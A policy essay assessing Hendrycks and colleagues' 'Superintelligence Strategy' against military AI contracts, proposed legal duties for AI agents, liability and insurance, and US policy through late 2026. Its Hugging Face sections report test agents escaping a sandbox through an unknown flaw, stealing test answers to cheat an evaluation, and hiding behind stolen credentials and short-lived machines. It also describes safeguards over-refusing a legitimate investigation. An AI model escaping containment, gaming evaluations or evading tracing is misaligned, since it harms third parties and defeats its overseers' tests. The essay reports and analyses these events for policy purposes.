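Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilising AI projects from data centres that only run consumer services. Military contracts make that harder. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop national security uses of AI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). These are modest sums for companies that spend billions on training, but all four also develop frontier models.

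The same laboratory may now answer questions from the public, help plan military operations and train its next model. In a war, an enemy might regard a data centre that supports military operations as a lawful target, whatever else it is used for. Military use also makes inspection harder, because a government will not readily admit foreign inspectors to a building where it does secret work.

Housing military AI in separate buildings would help. Governments already run much of their classified software on dedicated systems, and a state could promise to keep military work out of the data centres where laboratories train new models. But the military's models would still come from those centres, so a rival might consider the whole laboratory part of the armed forces.

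An American court has used a somewhat similar argument. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which lets it bar contractors from using Claude in their defence work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that it did so under two laws. A California court rejected one designation in August as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery, but the majority held it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

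The court said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but that a supply chain risk depends on what a company does, not why (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

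OpenAI has kept its Pentagon work while setting similar limits. Its contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But records that The Intercept sued to obtain show that the Pentagon had asked for a tool with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic therefore seems to be at least as much about who enforces the limits as about what they are.

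The Pentagon is reasonably concerned, because a commander cannot rely on software whose maker might block an order during a battle. But a model that rarely refuses also removes one obstacle to a reckless order. A rule within the chain of command would be a better safeguard than a company's veto, if the rule exists and officers follow it.

These disputes also affect how a rival sees the laboratories. Kurir reports that the Pentagon intended to remove Claude by the end of August but was still using it in late September, which suggests that armed forces quickly come to depend on a particular frontier model. Officials also threatened to make Anthropic comply by using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry. A rival could conclude that Washington can take over a frontier laboratory when it wants to, and that no large American training run is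 purely commercial.

### What would refusing military AI cost?

A state that refused all military AI could make war more likely. If China could send thousands of drones across the Taiwan Strait and the defenders had few of their own, China would expect to lose less by invading. A stronger conventional defence also reduces the pressure to threaten nuclear strikes or attack data centres, much as American guided weapons were meant to make NATO less reliant on using nuclear weapons early in a war.

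This argument is strongest for drones, though the drones the United States has ordered only partly fit it. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres across at its narrowest, so drones with a range of 15 kilometres would help only if they were already on Taiwan or on ships nearby. Taiwan's defenders would also need long-range drones, and they would need to stockpile both kinds before a blockade began.

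The same argument justifies some uses of AI in command and control. Ships and bases may have only seconds to stop a large missile attack, and a human who must approve every interception could be too slow. Shooting down incoming missiles is also unlikely to start a flash war, because it destroys nothing on the attacker's territory. Software that tracks nuclear launchers or missile submarines is harder to justify, because a state could resist an invasion without it.

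The Pentagon could also wait longer before adopting new models. Few tasks in logistics, translation or routine planning need a model less than 30 days old, and waiting would give testers more time to learn how a model behaves in a crisis. Cyber defence is an exception, because attackers will use new models as soon as they can. Elsewhere, a delay of six months or a year would do the armed forces little harm and give rivals less reason to see each new frontier model as a weapon.

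## Why would legal rules for AI agents make a country more competitive?

A government can order its armed forces to use AI, but a business will hand work to an AI agent only if it expects to gain more than it risks. Hendrycks and colleagues say more about how their legal rules for agents would work than about why the rules would make a country stronger. They propose duties for each agent, along with institutions that make someone answerable for what it does.

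### What would an agent owe to other people?

The proposal gives agents three duties:

- Reasonable care: an agent should take as much care to avoid harming the public as a reasonable person would in the same situation. Harm here means crimes and civil wrongs, not causing offence. How much care is reasonable depends on the context, so an agent might explain weapons materials to a verified professional but not to a stranger.
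- Honesty: an agent should not say anything it knows to be false. This is stricter than the law for people, who may lie in most situations. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI has a weaker claim to free speech, and that it is easier to test an AI for lying than a person.
- Loyalty and candour: an agent should put the interests of its principal, the person it acts for, ahead of its own or anyone else's, and tell the principal whatever they need to know to give informed consent.

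An agent may keep a secret from the public but not from its principal. An agent selling a house, for example, can refuse to tell a buyer the lowest price the owner would take, but it has to tell the owner about every serious offer. Companies and customers can decide the rest of an agent's behaviour, such as how formal or thorough it is.

The duties can conflict, for instance when a principal tells an agent to deceive a customer. Because Hendrycks and colleagues allow customisation only within the limits of the duties, they presumably want the agent to refuse. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and his coauthors, explicitly argues that developers should build agents to refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe and his coauthors would place legal duties on the agents themselves, while Hendrycks and colleagues hold only people and companies accountable.

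### Why regulate the act and not the intention?

Most serious crimes require both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. Someone who takes another person's suitcase by mistake is not a thief. It is unclear how a court could establish what an AI intended, or whether it intends anything, and the person who deployed it may have had no illegal purpose. Under a law that requires intent, there may then be a prohibited act but no offender. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want to prevent AI from carrying out acts the law prohibits, whatever its state of mind. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin similarly argue that the law should judge AI by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people who design and use it responsible.

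This works well for acts like breaking into a computer, but less well for acts that are illegal only because of the intention behind them. A trader may lawfully place a buy order and then cancel it, unless the trader placed it only to move the price. Banning cancelled orders would stop a lot of ordinary trading, so regulators would need another test, such as the pattern of an agent's orders. The duty of honesty also depends on a state of mind, because a false statement is a lie only if the agent knows it is false. Hendrycks and colleagues are assuming that tests of what an AI knows will be good enough for a court.

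### What would make somebody answerable?

Under the proposal, every agent would have a unique identifier linking it to a person or company with legal responsibility for it. Agents would normally refuse to deal with any agent that lacked this link or had only other AI agents behind it. Several services would build on the identifiers:

- Insurers would cover losses that agents cause.
- Reputation systems would record how agents had behaved.
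- Agents would put up collateral that pays the other side if they break an agreement, with mediators to settle disputes.
- Oversight services would have people review an agent's decisions, and "action firewalls" would block actions that broke legal or ethical standards.

Alan Chan and his coauthors develop similar ideas in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) and also cover ways to detect and undo harmful actions. Noam Kolt warns in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways of controlling a human agent, such as pay, supervision and penalties, may work poorly on software that acts very fast and has no salary to lose. This makes it more important to give the people behind the agent a reason to control it.

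Hendrycks and colleagues would not give AI legal rights for now, because they see no clear benefit and the harm could be irreversible. AIs can be copied in seconds, while people take decades to raise, so AIs that could vote and own property might soon outnumber people. They also argue that intelligence doesn't make an AI moral, and that nobody is likely to settle soon whether AI is conscious. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue the opposite in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, because an AI that can own property and make contracts has something to lose, and so a reason to cooperate with people. Their argument concerns future AIs with goals of their own, and an agent that books deliveries does not need property. Waiting seems sensible, since a government can grant a right later more easily than it can take one back.

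### One accident under the rules

Suppose a shop shares a server with an accounting firm and tells an AI agent to tidy up the shop's files. The agent deletes the accounting firm's records, and the firm spends $200,000 reconstructing them.

1. The agent has breached its duty of care, because a reasonable person would have checked whose files they were. It doesn't matter whether it meant any harm.
2. The identifier in the server's log leads the accountants to the shop. Without it, they might know only that somebody with a valid password had deleted the files.
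3. The agent has to tell the shop what it did, and it may not lie to the accountants about it.
4. The shop's insurer pays. If the agent had put up $20,000 in collateral, the accountants could claim that at once, but it would cover only a tenth of their loss.
5. The accident goes on the agent's record, and other companies can see it. The record becomes less useful once the developer updates the agent, since the new version may behave differently.

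The proposal does not settle how the shop and the developer should divide the $200,000 loss. American courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the loss it was likely to prevent. Suppose that asking a person before each deletion costs the shop $500 a year and cuts the annual chance of this accident from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The precaution then saves an average of $1,800 a year, which is 0.9 percent of $200,000. By that test, the shop was careless if it turned the question off, and the developer was careless if it never offered one.

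Existing law would produce many of the same results as the proposal. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Nearly every American state already recognises contracts that software makes without a human reviewing them. The proposal would make the most difference where the injured party can't find out whose agent caused the harm, or where the law requires intent.

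### From clear rules to national strength

Hendrycks and colleagues don't directly explain how the rules would help a country compete, though they do say that insurance would let more people take part in the agent economy. They also warn that overly strict rules could damage economic security and therefore national security. But their table of threats and responses lists the duty of loyalty and candour as a remedy for "erosion of control", in which people gradually hand their decisions over to AI. That reason for the duty has more to do with safety than with competing against China.

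The missing argument is probably that companies hold back from using agents when they cannot tell how much an accident would cost them. Clear liability and insurance would turn an unknown loss into a known expense, so more companies would use agents, and for more valuable work. The economy would then produce more, and the country would become stronger.

For example, an agent might save a company $100,000 a year but have a 2 percent annual chance of causing a $2 million loss. The expected loss is $40,000 a year, so the agent is worth using. But if the company thinks the chance could be anywhere from 1 to 8 percent, the expected loss ranges from $20,000 to $160,000, and a cautious company will wait. An insurer with thousands of customers can estimate the chance better. If it charges $50,000 a year to cover the loss, the company can count on keeping the other $50,000 in savings.

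Making developers liable could also prevent accidents. If a $1 million repair to the agent halved the chance of loss for 1,000 such companies, it would save each $20,000 a year, or $20 million in total. A developer that had to cover the losses would pay for this repair, which no single customer would fund.

Jackson (2026) supports the last step of the argument in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, saying that countries should compete on the net benefit of AI after subtracting losses from accidents, and that a late adopter that manages risk well could overtake an early one. Suppose two countries each gain 100 units a year from AI. The first loses 30 of them to accidents, and the second starts two years later but loses only 10. The second catches up nine years after the first started. However, Jackson argues for risk management in general, and liability is only one way to achieve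 it.

### Does liability slow companies down?

The technology industry complains mainly about having to follow many different rules. Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association told a panel in December 2026 that inconsistent state laws burden small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). The association itself assumed how much faster adoption would be, so the estimate is poor evidence that state laws are slowing adoption.

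Research on older products suggests that liability's effect on innovation depends on how much liability companies face. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that higher liability costs went with more product research up to a point, but very high costs went with less. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patents for medical implants fell by about a third relative to other medical devices after lawsuits in the 1990s led DuPont and other suppliers to stop selling materials to implant makers. The suppliers had earned little from implants compared with what they stood to lose in court. Companies that give away AI models or sell small components for agents could be in the same position, so a rule that made everyone in the supply chain liable for the whole loss might well reduce adoption of agents.

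Unclear liability also creates extra work for companies. After the first AI break-ins of summer 2026, *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) advised companies to document every decision about an AI's safeguards before making it, so they could defend themselves against a charge of recklessness. Companies have to do this work without knowing what standard a court will apply.

Companies have started using AI agents without waiting for legal rules. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which nearly a quarter used agents at least moderately but only one in five had a mature system for governing them. The survey can't show how many other companies have avoided AI because of uncertainty about the rules. But it does suggest that clearer rules would affect what companies trust agents to do more than whether they try them.

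Insurance may be the hardest part of the proposal to provide. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some policies. They are cautious partly because many customers depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1 percent annual chance of a $100,000 loss. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer pays about $10 million every year. If they all come from one flaw in a shared model, it pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in the year the flaw appears. The average annual payout is the same, but the second pattern could bankrupt the insurer. Governments might have to cover the largest losses, as the United States agreed to do for nuclear power in 1957.

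### Who would answer for the Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) later said the agents were its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability without the filters that normally stop dangerous requests. The agents were supposed to reach the outside only through a program that fetched software packages, but they found a previously unknown flaw in it and got onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and stole them from its database. According to a complaint described in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), about 700 agents took part.

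The agents plainly breached the duty of care by breaking into somebody else's computers. They also arguably breached the duty of loyalty by trying to cheat when OpenAI wanted to measure their ability.

It is much less clear whether anyone committed a crime. Cohen and colleagues suggest that prosecutors could use the part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that covers reckless damage. But it applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization", so the access must be intentional even if the damage is only reckless. The security expert Bruce Schneier asks how the case differs from that of Robert Morris, who released a self-copying program in 1988 as an experiment (Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). An appeals court upheld Morris's conviction. One difference is that Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers,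 whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside the test.

The law professor Ryan Calo also doubts that a criminal case would succeed, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. Another law professor, Gabriel Weil, points out that OpenAI would have been liable if an employee had broken into Hugging Face, but the law currently treats an AI agent very differently. Britain may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be an offence there to release a dangerous system through recklessness or negligence.

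Civil cases are more promising, though Hugging Face said in the summer that it would not sue for the time being. Two others have:

- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI in September. It wants no damages, only a court order against further unauthorised access. Its founder told Axios that harm by an AI agent should lead back to "a responsible human" or company (Lotz, 2026, in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.
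- California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable". He is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), and wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied to Bonta that he was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Even if this is true, it would not prove that OpenAI took reasonable care, because American courts have long accepted that a whole industry can be careless.

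The non-profit's suit relies partly on AB 316, a California law that stops companies from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm on its own. This is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues want, but it removes only one defence. OpenAI can still argue that it could not have foreseen the attack, though Calo expects that argument to become harder to make now that such an attack has happened. Courts can therefore clarify the law without new legislation, but only case by case, after harm has occurred.

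### Would identifiers have helped?

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model had carried it out (Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. An identifier that stayed attached to the agents could have linked them to OpenAI five days earlier.

But the agents would probably not have shown an identifier. They used stolen credentials, ran from many short-lived virtual machines and hid their instructions on public services. Refusing to deal with unidentified agents would not have kept them out either, because they got in through a flaw in the software that processed datasets. Identifiers are suited to agents that do business openly. To trace an agent that is hiding, investigators need records from the companies whose computers it runs on. Those records have to cover models still in testing, because this attack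 began during testing.

Hugging Face, the victim, tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events using leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. In the emergency, the American company switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If a different identifier had let the commercial models verify who Hugging Face was, the duty of care would have allowed them to help, much as it allows an agent to discuss weapons materials with a verified professional. Poorly designed safeguards can therefore send business to a rival.

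### The law in late 2026

The United States has no federal law that sets out the duties of AI agents. In early 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology began work on voluntary standards for agents, including how they should identify themselves and prove what their owners have authorised them to do. Most AI legislation has come from the states, which passed 131 AI laws in 2025 by the industry association's count.

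The Trump administration has tried to override state laws, a step known as preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main attempts:

- In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money.
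- In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Colorado had already replaced its AI act with a weaker one in May.

None of these is a statute, and Congress has been reluctant to pass one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Even without a statute, political pressure has sometimes stopped state bills. A Utah bill that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

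The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but one of the bill's sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but it is unclear what they will do about AI, and states may act before Congress does (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

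The argument over preemption has little bearing on cases like the accountants' lost files, because the FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable law in place. State courts would still decide who pays for most accidents involving agents. A company that operates in every state could comply with a single federal rule on transparency and still face 50 versions of negligence law. If Congress wants companies to adopt agents faster, a common liability rule would probably help more than barring states from requiring safety reports.

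European Union law is clearer on some kinds of harm. From 9 December 2026, its revised product liability rules cover defective software, including AI, and an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. They apply to injury and to damage to private property or personal data, but not to purely business losses, so the accountants would have to rely on national law. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight and automatic records for AI in high-risk uses such as hiring, but it has no separate duties for agents.

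China relies mostly on general civil law and on rules for particular services, such as its requirement since September 2025 that companies label AI-generated content. In a case reported in January 2026, a chatbot gave a user a wrong answer after promising to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. A court in Hangzhou held that an AI cannot make a binding promise and that the company was liable only if it had been at fault. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, the court took the view that an AI has no legal standing of its own, but its ruling left the user without compensation.

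None of the three has a clear lead. A European consumer has the best claim against a software maker, while American companies face the most uncertainty because so many states and courts are involved. American companies have still adopted agents quickly, which suggests that legal clarity is a fairly small part of national competitiveness in AI.

### Would these rules worry a rival?

China has no reason to fear American insurance policies or a register of agents, and they might even make it safer. Schneier remarks that if a Chinese company's model had broken into Hugging Face, the result would have been "an international crisis". The danger is greater under MAIM, because if the agents had come from China and broken into an OpenAI data centre, Washington could easily have mistaken an accident for a maiming attack.

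A state could also order a maiming attack and blame it on a runaway agent. That excuse would be less useful if both governments agreed to take responsibility for agents operating from their territory, regardless of intent. Identifiers that both governments could check would help clear up genuine accidents, which matters because five days is a long wait during a crisis. The identifiers would not expose deliberate sabotage, since no government would put a real one on an agent it sent to carry out an attack.

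The rules could also slow down the work that rivals fear most, an intelligence recursion. Most of the proposed institutions would not affect a recursion, because it would take place inside a laboratory, among agents that have no customers and no need for a good reputation, but liability for escapes would. After the July intrusion, OpenAI tightened its internal controls "at the cost of research velocity". A laboratory that expected to pay heavily for an escape would have more reason to tighten its controls before one happened.

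If the rules speed up adoption, however, they will also increase demand for data centres and the revenue that pays for frontier research. Governments could limit this effect by making ordinary business accidents cheap to insure, with a cap on what a small supplier might owe, while leaving laboratories to bear the full cost of accidents in frontier testing.

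## How does the proposal compare with America's AI Action Plan?

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025, less than five months after *Superintelligence Strategy*. The plan's title begins "Winning the Race", and it opens with a statement from Donald Trump that the country must have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The officials who signed its introduction argue that whoever has the largest AI industry will set the world's technical standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. In the White House (2025) press release, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, identifies China as the opponent.

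AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, shows three groups of measures, which the White House calls pillars:

- Innovation: remove regulations, encourage openly available models, pay for research, and get businesses, agencies and the armed forces to use AI sooner.
- Infrastructure: speed up permits for data centres, fabs and power plants, open federal land to them, enlarge the electricity grid and train the electricians it will need.
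- Diplomacy and security: sell complete American AI systems to allies, keep advanced chips from adversaries, and test the most capable models for national security risks.

Hujber counts more than 90 federal actions in the plan. They are nonbinding policy goals, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, and most would have agencies use their existing powers and money.

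### Where do the two documents agree?

| Subject | *Superintelligence Strategy* | AI Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing | Subsidise AI chip fabs at home, because Taiwan's could be lost | Bring chipmaking home with faster permits and fewer conditions on CHIPS Act money; silent on Taiwan |
| Military adoption | Drones, command and control, and cyber offence, with human approval of escalatory attacks | Adopt AI "aggressively" and automate military work; silent on human approval of attacks |
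| Rules for AI agents | Legal duties, identifiers and insurance | Silent |
| Immigration | Reliable visas for AI scientists | Silent |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter | Judge each release, and withhold models that could help make weapons of mass destruction | Encourage them, and let developers decide |
| Export controls | Track every advanced chip, mainly to keep them from terrorists and rogue states | Track chips and control more chipmaking parts, to deny them to adversaries |
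| Data-centre security | Protect against terrorists and insiders; do not fortify against a superpower | Build high-security centres for military and intelligence use |
| China | Mutual deterrence, with inspections | Win the race and counter Chinese influence in international bodies; silent on inspections and mutual limits |

The proposal and the plan agree most closely on chips and the armed forces, but they differ on immigration. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a survey in which 60 percent of non-citizens with AI doctorates working in the United States reported serious immigration difficulties, and many said these made them more likely to leave. The White House proposed to train Americans instead. Two months after publishing the plan, Trump moved away from the proposal on immigration by imposing a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign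 specialists.

The plan's closest counterpart to the proposal's measures on AI agents is an instruction to review the Federal Trade Commission's past cases to ensure that they don't advance theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". Hendrycks and colleagues also want to avoid burdening companies, but by settling who is liable.

Both documents anticipate that AI will displace workers. The plan offers retraining and a research hub to study the labour market. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that retraining could keep up if AI improves quickly. They suggest charging a value-added tax on AI services, with rebates, or giving every citizen a share of the country's compute that only that person could activate or lease out. A government can stop paying a rebate, so the compute shares are meant to give people some bargaining power after their labour has lost its value.

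Two of the plan's less noticed measures bear directly on MAIM. The first would have the intelligence agencies collect more information on foreign frontier AI projects, which is the lowest rung of MAIM's escalation ladder. The second would have the Pentagon sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to their computers in a national emergency. Any army would want such access in a war, but the agreements would also let a government lawfully take some of the companies' chips at short notice to try to build superintelligence.

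### Is leadership the same as a monopoly?

Hendrycks and colleagues reject three other strategies before presenting their own. One is to leave AI developers alone, with no required tests or export controls. Another is a voluntary pause, which they expect to fail because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify compliance. The last is a monopoly, which they associate with the Manhattan Project for AI that a congressional commission recommended in 2024.

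"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a government project to build superintelligence as a compound in the desert, where the government uses the Defense Production Act to assemble chips and leading researchers, many of them Chinese citizens. China could see the compound by satellite and would not wait for the result. In the paper's chart of possible outcomes, the project typically ends in extreme escalation. Even if nobody sabotages the project and it never produces superintelligence, Beijing still condemns the attempt, leaving America with damaged relations and little added power.

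The AI Action Plan contains no such project. It does not mention superintelligence, and it leaves frontier research to private companies. It says the main obstacle to benefiting from AI is slow adoption by large organisations, more than a lack of good models. Much of the dominance it seeks is commercial. If allied countries run their hospitals on American chips and software, China loses sales but is no less secure. The plan's introduction compares the contest to the space race, which did not take away the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

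The plan does not leave developers entirely alone. Besides export controls, it calls for the government to test frontier models in partnership with their developers, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want the tests to be mandatory. It would also require institutions with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, which is a nonproliferation measure of the kind the proposal recommends.

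America's AI Action Plan sets no limit on how large a lead in AI the country should seek or how quickly it should gain one. The White House wants the country to have the most powerful AI systems in the world and to discover the next "transformative paradigms". Hendrycks and colleagues also want America to be strong, but they warn that a rival will not tolerate too large a disadvantage in AI. An official who followed the plan faithfully would have no reason to hesitate before starting an intelligence recursion. This difference hardly matters while AI companies are selling software, but it would matter a great deal if one of them were about to automate its research.

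### Should data centres be secure against a superpower?

The Action Plan calls for new technical standards so that data centres running AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". Hendrycks and colleagues think that level of protection is impractical for a large AI project and that pursuing it can raise the risk of escalation.

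They argue that no defence can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Adding many more chips later would be extremely difficult, and a rival could sabotage the site before it was finished. They also worry that even rumours of fortification could alarm a rival.

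The other part concerns secrets. Making companies fully secure against foreign spies could take years. At most American AI companies, Chinese citizens make up at least a tenth of the researchers, and many of their colleagues would struggle to get a security clearance. If companies dismissed them, many would go abroad, and the remaining researchers would have to move somewhere isolated. The dismissals and the move would look to Beijing like preparation for a superintelligence bid. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore ask only for enough security to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who might release a model out of conviction.

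The plan and the proposal conflict less than they seem to, because the plan's high-security data centres are for running models on secret data, while the proposal's warnings are mostly about sites that develop models. Hendrycks and colleagues also want AI in command and control. No army could sensibly run it on computers that China could read or alter, so their military advice seems to require some of the high-security data centres the White House wants.

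There are good reasons for high security even at the laboratories that train frontier models:

- A state that steals a model may not keep it safe. In 2017 hackers published tools they had taken from America's National Security Agency, and North Korea used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. A stolen model could likewise reach the terrorists whom Hendrycks and colleagues most want to stop.
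- Barriers that keep hackers out can also help to keep an AI in. OpenAI's agents got as far as Hugging Face because theirs failed. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend cutting outside connections if anyone attempts a recursion.
- An enemy who can tamper with a military model might cause an attack that no commander intended.

Protecting models from theft also need not end mutual vulnerability. A data centre that is secure against theft still depends on power lines, cooling equipment and a building that a missile could destroy. In principle, America could make its models very hard to steal while leaving its projects open to sabotage, as MAIM requires.

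But a rival that couldn't hack the data centre would lose its best way of learning what was happening inside, along with the mildest forms of sabotage. It would have to guess whether a bid for AI dominance was under way, and if it decided that one was, it would have only violent options left. Better cybersecurity could therefore make maiming attacks rarer but more destructive.

The risk of escalation also depends on a site's size. A secure centre with 50,000 H100 chips would need about 290 days for a training run that 500,000 chips could finish in 29. Rivals would have little to fear from it as a training site, although it could still run 5,000 copies of an AI researcher if each copy needed 10 chips. Modest secure centres for the armed forces seem well justified. The warning about escalation would apply much more strongly if the government held the largest training sites to the same security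 standard, unless rivals had another way to see what those sites were doing.

### What has Washington done since?

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which it described as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He directed the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data into a single platform. Researchers would use it to train scientific models and run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The department was to choose at least 20 problems in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear fusion and semiconductors, and show the platform working on one of them within 270 days.

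The project's stated purpose is to speed up science, and it does not ask anyone to build superintelligence, so despite the comparison it differs from the project that Hendrycks and colleagues warn against. But the order also describes a race for global dominance in AI, and the department that runs the platform designs America's nuclear warheads. A foreign government would have to look closely to distinguish the project from the Manhattan Project-style program that the congressional commission wanted.

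By September 2026, Trump faced pressure to restrain the AI industry, after AI agents had broken into outside systems and the heads of leading laboratories had called for slower progress. He refused, saying the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowing never to "stifle" AI, CBS News and the Associated Press reported. He has argued that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage and that existing law enforcement can deal with people who misuse the technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026).

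Instead he and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments, under which each company will:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack other systems "in unintended ways";
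2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
3. have an independent auditor or evaluator check them too;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed.

The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though its text says that turning the steps into law "may make sense" later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

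These commitments could make accidents less likely, and an outside evaluator might notice an intelligence recursion that a company had not announced. But they concern how carefully a company works and don't restrict what it may build, so a laboratory could honour all four and still begin a recursion. The auditors also report to the company's board, so their findings would not reassure Beijing unless somebody passed them on.

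On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its other members come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, so the report would be due around the start of February 2027.

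The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the founding memo directs the task force to coordinate prosecutions, protect American AI from misuse by foreign states and criminals, and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The task force also takes over the department's campaign against state AI laws. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the incoming Democratic majorities in Congress will investigate the AI companies, which could put more pressure on the industry than the task force does.

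### What does "super intelligence" now mean?

In these titles, "super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI. An order of 29 September required agencies to use the name wherever the law allows and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. In late October he promised to ban the older term from official documents. A few days later, in a post urging states to accept data centres for the money they bring, he said he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence", as quoted in RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026).

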